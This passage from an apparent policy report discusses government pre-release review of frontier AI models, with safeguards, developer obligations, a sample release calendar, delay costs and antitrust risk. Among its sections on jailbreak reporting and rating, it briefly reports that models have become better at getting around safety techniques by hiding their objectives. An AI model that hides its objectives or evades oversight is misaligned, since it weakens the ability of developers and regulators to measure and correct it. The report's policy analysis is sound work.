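Some critics think all of these designs focus on the wrong thing. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) accepts strong checks on frontier models' dangerous capabilities, but would let the organisation using a model decide whether the model may take a particular action. A hospital, for example, knows its patients and its legal duties better than an AI developer does, and it will have to answer for a mistake.

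That is sensible for ordinary errors, but it does nothing about a model that escapes during testing, before it has any customers. Rules on use can also burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans for AI involved in decisions such as hiring. Read literally, it might have applied to a business that advertised a job on social media.

Liability law would let developers release what they like but make them pay for any harm that results. This is attractive because nobody has to agree on a test beforehand, and the company, which knows its models best, chooses the precautions. The proposed AI LEAD Act would make developers strictly liable for "unreasonably dangerous" AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that such a law would have discouraged the kind of experimentation that produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

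But liability is probably too weak a deterrent for catastrophes. Alder could not pay for $1 billion in damage, and once a lawsuit was large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of a larger one would give it no more reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would want an expert to audit the model before setting a price.

Others favor voluntary testing. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) favors having CAISI collaborate with developers, and warns that even informal vetting leaves them unsure how much influence the government has over releases. In an interview with Lawfare, Ball discussed a voluntary scheme he had proposed with Kevin Frazier, in which officials would "kick the tires" of new models. Such a scheme would cost little and could begin at once, but developers could ignore results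 they disliked.

### Safeguards against arbitrary decisions

Any design that lets officials stop a model also lets them stop it for bad reasons. The Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI version of the FDA to punish companies that politicians dislike. Five safeguards would make that harder:

- **Published criteria.** Developers should know what result will cause officials to step in. The same applies to early access, and the Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.
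- **Time limits.** If officials miss a deadline, the developer should be free to release. Otherwise they can refuse a model simply by not answering.
- **Written reasons.** Officials should name the danger and the evidence for it. If some of the evidence is secret, they can publish a summary and show the rest to a judge.
- **Judicial review.** A court should be able to examine the evidence quickly, as well as the legal authority. One of Anthropic's options would make the agency go to court before it could impose any penalty, with temporary orders for emergencies.
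- **Expiry dates.** A restriction should end unless officials make the case for it again.

These protections will sometimes slow officials down, because they have to write reasons and prepare for court. That delay could be harmful if an attack is under way. Letting officials act first and defend the order within days would avoid most of the delay.

The directive of 12 June met almost none of these conditions. The GPT-5.6 preview is harder to assess because officials only made a request, which left OpenAI with no order to appeal.

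Even if legislators wrote all five safeguards into law, officials who found the formal procedure too demanding could still telephone the company instead. To discourage this, a law could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a release, and to publish the record after, say, 90 days. Companies might still agree to requests they disliked, but the public would at least find out how often officials had made them.

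## What the trend means for developers

The leading developers have already changed how they release models, without waiting for Congress to decide how to regulate them. These changes show what scrutiny means for developers in practice. They are a better guide than the plentiful advice from law firms, which are paid to prepare clients for rules that may never apply to them.

### What developers now do before a release

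Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed US officials its plans and what the models could do, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. At launch, OpenAI limited the model's cyber uses to defensive work, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

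Anthropic made four promises when it got Fable 5 back, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

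Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so early access was not new, but the other promises went further. It is not public whether Anthropic kept those promises when it released Fable 5.1. Google, Microsoft and xAI also have agreements with CAISI, but much less is public about what they do before a particular launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cooperated but asked for something different. OpenAI said that government control of early access keeps the best tools from people who need them, and that it accepted this as a short-term step. Altman nevertheless called it "a very productive process" when speaking to CNBC, according to Axios. Anthropic wanted "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, which is understandable since it is the only company to have received an order.

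GPT-6.2 went straight to subscribers in November, so The Information overstated the trend in June when it called staged release the "new normal" for companies with cutting-edge models. Developers seem to have kept up early contact with officials more than limited previews.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus for a stock market listing on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) describes an earlier copy. In it, the company told investors that the government could again take measures like the June export restrictions, and that these could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome. Nolan adds that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases,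 go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic also warned that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

These warnings are weak evidence about how likely another restriction is. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, so its lawyers list nearly every risk. Unlike many risk factors, though, this one describes something that had already happened, four months earlier.

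The listing also gave Anthropic a reason to settle quickly in June. Semafor reported that Anthropic's staff flocked to Washington after the directive, and observed that it is hard to sell shares in a company when one of its main products is off the market. A developer that wasn't planning to list might have held out longer or gone to court.

### Preparing a model for review

Developers now have a reason to talk to more officials, and to start earlier. By 12 June Anthropic had spent about seven weeks working with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies, and Commerce still sent the directive. Early notice therefore doesn't protect a company by itself, but it may help a developer learn of an objection in time to fix the problem privately.

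The developer also has to reserve staff and time for the testing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to assess their own models' cyber skills and ensure that some employees have security clearances. Because the benchmark is secret, a company with no cleared staff may be unable to discuss why its model passed the threshold, and a clearance can take months to get.

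A limited preview also has some value for the developer. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, which is hard to learn from attacks in a laboratory. But about 20 organisations is a small sample, and people defending computer networks are not typical users.

Developers now need more evidence to support claims about safety. OpenAI's automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single A100, an older AI chip. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch.

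Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw. After the directive, Anthropic also tested eight weaker models, and all of them could do the same, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic published this result 18 days after the directive. A developer that can run such a comparison within hours has a better chance of calming officials before they act.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The rating depends heavily on how a company combines the scores, and Anthropic's June outline did not specify a method. Suppose a jailbreak scores 0 out of 3 for added capability, 1 for breadth, and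 3 each for ease of use and discoverability. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which sounds worrying. Multiplying them gives 0, which is closer to the truth because the jailbreak adds nothing to what the attacker could already do.

Better evidence may also become harder to produce, and officials could ask for proof that developers no longer know how to provide. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

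Satisfying officials can also make the product worse. The filter Anthropic added to Fable blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless programming requests and passes them to an older model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. Businesses with confidential files may not want Anthropic to keep their data for 30 days.

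### Nationality checks, security and sudden withdrawal

After the directive, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, but it is unclear how many developers have built nationality checks.

A developer could ask each user for a passport, or ask business customers to vouch for their employees. Passport checks would drive away some users and leave the developer storing documents that thieves would want. Relying on employers is cheaper, but the developer then depends on records it cannot see. Checking the developer's own staff also carries a legal risk, because American law restricts discrimination by citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over how it had checked workers' documents to comply with export controls.

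Nationality checks protect a developer's American revenue by letting it cut off foreigners without disrupting Americans. But they could also make orders to cut off foreigners more common, because such orders would do less harm at home and officials may feel less pressure to lift them.

Giving officials a model also creates another place someone could steal it from. The safest arrangement for the developer is to let them test it on the company's own servers. If they insist on a secure government facility, the company needs to settle who may enter, what the staff may copy and when they must delete the copies. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to study those terms before agreeing to take part. It also warns that someone could later subpoena information about software flaws that a company has shared with the government's clearinghouse.

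A plan for suddenly withdrawing a model has to work outside business hours. The June directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company had 90 minutes to comply. It needed someone with the authority to switch off its best product, a way to reach the cloud companies that resold it, and older models that could take over the work. Because the directive also barred foreign employees, a developer should know in advance which of its engineers could still work on the fix.

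Trouble can also start with a business partner. Amazon, whose researchers reported the jailbreak, invests in Anthropic but also sells rival models. One analyst told Fortune (2026) that Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". But the findings may simply have worried Amazon, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic before telling the White House. Whatever the motive, a developer benefits from answering jailbreak reports quickly. Anthropic has since set up a public programme for reporting Fable jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

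### A release calendar

To see how these steps fit together, suppose Northgate, the imaginary laboratory in the thresholds example, decides on 4 January 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it in the United States and the EU on 1 June. It has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU's code of practice.

| Date (2027) | Step | Why Northgate does it |
|---|---|---|
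| By 18 January | Notify the European Commission about the training run | EU law |
| January to April | Assess risks, protect the weights and seal off test environments | EU law, though lawyers dispute how far it applies before launch; otherwise prudence |
| 1 April | Ask US officials whether the model is covered | Voluntary |
| 19 April | Give US officials access for 30 days, while UK AISI and private evaluators run their own tests | Voluntary |
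| By 18 May | Rehearse a shutdown and prepare an older model as a substitute | Prudence |
| By 19 May | Have a safety framework in place and publish a report on the model | State law |
| By 19 May | Complete the technical documents and training summary, and send the AI Office its report | EU law; the report follows the voluntary code |
| 19 May | Give trusted partners access for 13 days | Voluntary |
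| From 19 May | Report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York | State and EU law; the EU's exact deadlines come from the code |
| 1 June | Release the model to everyone | Northgate's decision |

The 43-day wait between the handover on 19 April and the general release is entirely voluntary, because the laws set deadlines for documents but no waiting period. If officials said on 2 April that the model was not covered, Northgate could launch as soon as it had finished its own safety work.

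Northgate should have its documents ready for 19 May rather than 1 June. California's law treats a model as deployed when a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A bank that uses the model to look for holes in its network is arguably using it rather than evaluating it. OpenAI dated Astra's system card 3 September, the day the model's limited release began.

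The schedule has no spare days, so if officials find a serious problem on 17 May, Northgate will miss its 1 June date. It would therefore be unwise to announce that date to customers. The NSA also has no deadline for answering the question Northgate asks on 1 April, which could cause trouble. If no answer has come by 19 April, Northgate could still hand over the model then and treat it as covered.

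### What a 30-day delay costs

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day. Most of that would continue during a new model's delay, since customers can keep using older models. If a new flagship model added 10% to revenue while it was on sale, a 30-day delay would cost Anthropic about $550 million. A 13-day delay, like the preview of GPT-5.6, would cost about $240 million, and a 43-day delay like Northgate's about $790 million.

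The 10% is a guess, and doubling it would double the costs. Anthropic's growth gives a rough check. Its revenue rose 45% in three months, or about 13% a month. If new models caused all of that growth, delaying them all by a month would cut that month's revenue by about 12%. They surely didn't cause all of it, so 10% may be a little high for the first month. But customers who leave for a rival during the delay may stay away for much longer.

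The cost also depends on what else the developer is doing. If Northgate needs until 10 May to finish its own safety work, officials' access from 19 April delays the release by only nine days. A delay saves some computing costs, but perhaps not many, because Anthropic has already committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. A delay is most expensive when officials hold back one developer but not its competitors. If they delay every leading developer by the same amount, customers have no better model to switch to, and much of the revenue arrives late instead of disappearing.

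On the same assumption, one day of delay costs about $18 million, or 18 times California's maximum fine for a violation. A rational company would worry much more about an unpublished review that could delay its product than about a law with published penalties.

### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

Most small developers face few new duties, because they don't train models above the computing thresholds or earn enough revenue to trigger the main state rules. The exceptions are small companies with unusually capable models. Corvid, another of the imaginary developers, spends $300 million a year and has a model that would pass a government hacking test. During a month's wait, it would spend $25 million with no new product to sell, and unlike Anthropic, it might not have older models bringing in money. It also may not know that its model is covered until an official contacts it.

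American open-weight developers are currently in the most favourable position, but their reported exemption from the administration's framework may not last. If an open model matched the best closed ones at hacking, officials could act only before its release. A developer that could publish a model's weights in May might therefore be blocked from publishing them in July.

An open-weight developer can still offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3. This is a small burden for the developer and gives it a last chance to decide against releasing the weights. The exemption doesn't help in Europe, where developers of open models with systemic risk have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones.

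Ropes & Gray points out that a foreign developer could cause national security concerns in its own country by sending a model to an American intelligence agency for secret evaluation. A French company might reasonably refuse, especially if French ministries use its model. It could offer the model to CAISI or UK AISI instead, but nobody outside the framework knows whether the US government would accept that.

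American export rules can still apply to a foreign company that stays outside the scheme, because they cover items located in the United States, whoever made them. A European model running in a Virginia data centre could therefore be subject to a similar directive. The June withdrawal has given foreign companies a selling point with customers who want a supplier that the US government can't switch off, but it is only convincing if they host the model outside the United States.

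### Businesses that build on other companies' models

A company that builds its product on someone else's model can lose that product without having done anything wrong. Buying through a cloud platform doesn't prevent this, since Amazon's customers lost access to Fable too. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their contracts with AI suppliers and make contingency plans. It also notes that American staff on multinational teams may have a tool they are not allowed to share with a foreign colleague in the same office.

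Contracts can help with money but not with access. A supplier will almost always insist on a clause that excuses it when it obeys the law, and no customer can bargain that away. A customer can reasonably ask for:

- a refund for the days without access;
- a guaranteed older model at a lower price;
- prompt notice of any government restriction that the supplier may lawfully disclose;
- the right to leave the contract if the restriction lasts more than, say, 30 days.

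A tested backup model would have been useful in June, because the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models. A customer that had already tested its software on Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched that evening, though with worse results, while one that had tuned everything to Fable might have needed weeks. A backup from another American developer protects against an order to one company, and a stored copy of an open-weight model also protects against orders to several companies.

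Customers should also watch for less obvious changes, such as Fable's stricter filter. Anthropic said it would notify users when the filter blocked a request, but those notices may go unread if an automated system is sending the requests. A business that relies on a model for long programming jobs could see its error rate rise even though its supplier never went offline.

Developers can plan for late launches. Levi and colleagues warn customers to expect delays in the public release of new frontier models. A start-up that promises its investors a product based on next spring's model risks being delayed by a review it doesn't control.

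### Whether scrutiny favours large companies

Much of the evidence suggests that scrutiny helps big companies. The large developers that officials briefed on the framework can plan their launches around it, while most smaller and open-source developers cannot. Large companies are also more likely to be trusted partners, and Ropes & Gray warns that this could create a tiered system in which some businesses regularly get the best models first.

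Compliance costs that don't grow with a company's size have a similar effect. Suppose cleared staff, secure facilities, outside evaluators and lawyers cost $10 million a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year, so it would pay 0.015% of its revenue. Corvid would pay more than 3% of its budget. Voluntary schemes can impose these costs too. Ropes & Gray expects that participation could become the standard of care if most of the industry takes part, and a company that stayed out might look careless if something went wrong.

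The government's known restrictions have all fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI. Fable was off the market for 19 days while competitors kept selling their models. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue spare small companies by design, and the reported exemption for open models helps the leaders' cheaper rivals. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. Anthropic has an interest in making that argument, but Fable's withdrawal in June is a fair example of the disadvantage it describes.

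These effects depend on how close a developer is to the frontier. A developer far behind it probably gains a little, because it has few duties and its strongest competitors face delays. The leaders lose some sales but get to know the officials and help write the standards. Developers just below the frontier are worst off if they have a model about to cross the threshold, no experience of the review and no revenue from older products. If scrutiny entrenches the largest companies, it will probably do so by discouraging investors from funding other developers' first models above the threshold.

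Publishing the framework would remove much of the large companies' advantage while barely weakening security. Reducing the fixed costs is harder, though the government could pay for small developers' tests or let them use its secure facilities.

### When governments' demands conflict

A developer that sells in several countries may face conflicting demands from two governments. The June directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable, which on its face included the staff of the EU's AI Office. If the Commission had ordered Anthropic to give them access while the directive was in force, Anthropic would have had to ask Commerce for a licence or defy one of the two governments. The Commission did not have the power to order access in June, but it has had it since August.

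Secrecy could cause a milder conflict. European officials expect a full account of a model's risks, but a developer may not be free to repeat what it learned from a classified American test. It can still send the results of its own tests, but these may be less alarming. The AI Office might then conclude that the company has been candid, without knowing about the most important finding.

Nationality checks raise a problem under European privacy law. A legal duty counts as a ground for collecting personal data only if EU or member-state law imposes it, so an American directive would not be enough. The developer would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs its users' privacy. It could probably show such an interest for a narrow check on users of a powerful cyber tool, but less easily for a check on everyone who uses a chatbot to write emails.

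The split between the United States and China is simpler but harder to fix. Zhou reports Anthropic's warning that Washington could restrict the company's dealings with customers linked to China, and that Beijing could limit access to American models in return. If that happened, a developer would lose those customers however good its compliance programme was.

Most of these conflicts are still hypothetical, and regulators often find a way around them. A developer can reduce the risk by agreeing in advance with both governments on who will test a model and what they may share. It can also launch later in one market, which is simple but gives up revenue there.

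### The antitrust suit over slowing down

Companies that try to jointly restrain themselves also face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

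The subscribers have a difficult case. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but executives can say similar things in public without agreeing to anything. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour. The law also lets companies lobby the government together for a rule that would limit competition. And the subscribers would have to show that a slowdown harmed them, even though OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two weeks before the suit and a stronger model two months after it.

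If the companies did agree to slow down, safety would be a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. Informal encouragement from officials wouldn't normally protect the companies either. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

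This matters most for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will accept evaluators inside the company regardless of what other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. To slow down, it would therefore need either an agreement with other developers, which might be illegal, or a law that applies to everyone. A law is much safer for the companies because obeying a federal limit is not conspiring with competitors.

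Until then, the legal risk depends heavily on what competitors agree to do. A shared scale for rating jailbreaks looks fairly low-risk, because courts usually tolerate technical standards that leave each company free to decide how to act. A joint promise to withhold every model above a certain score would be far riskier, even if it did more for safety.
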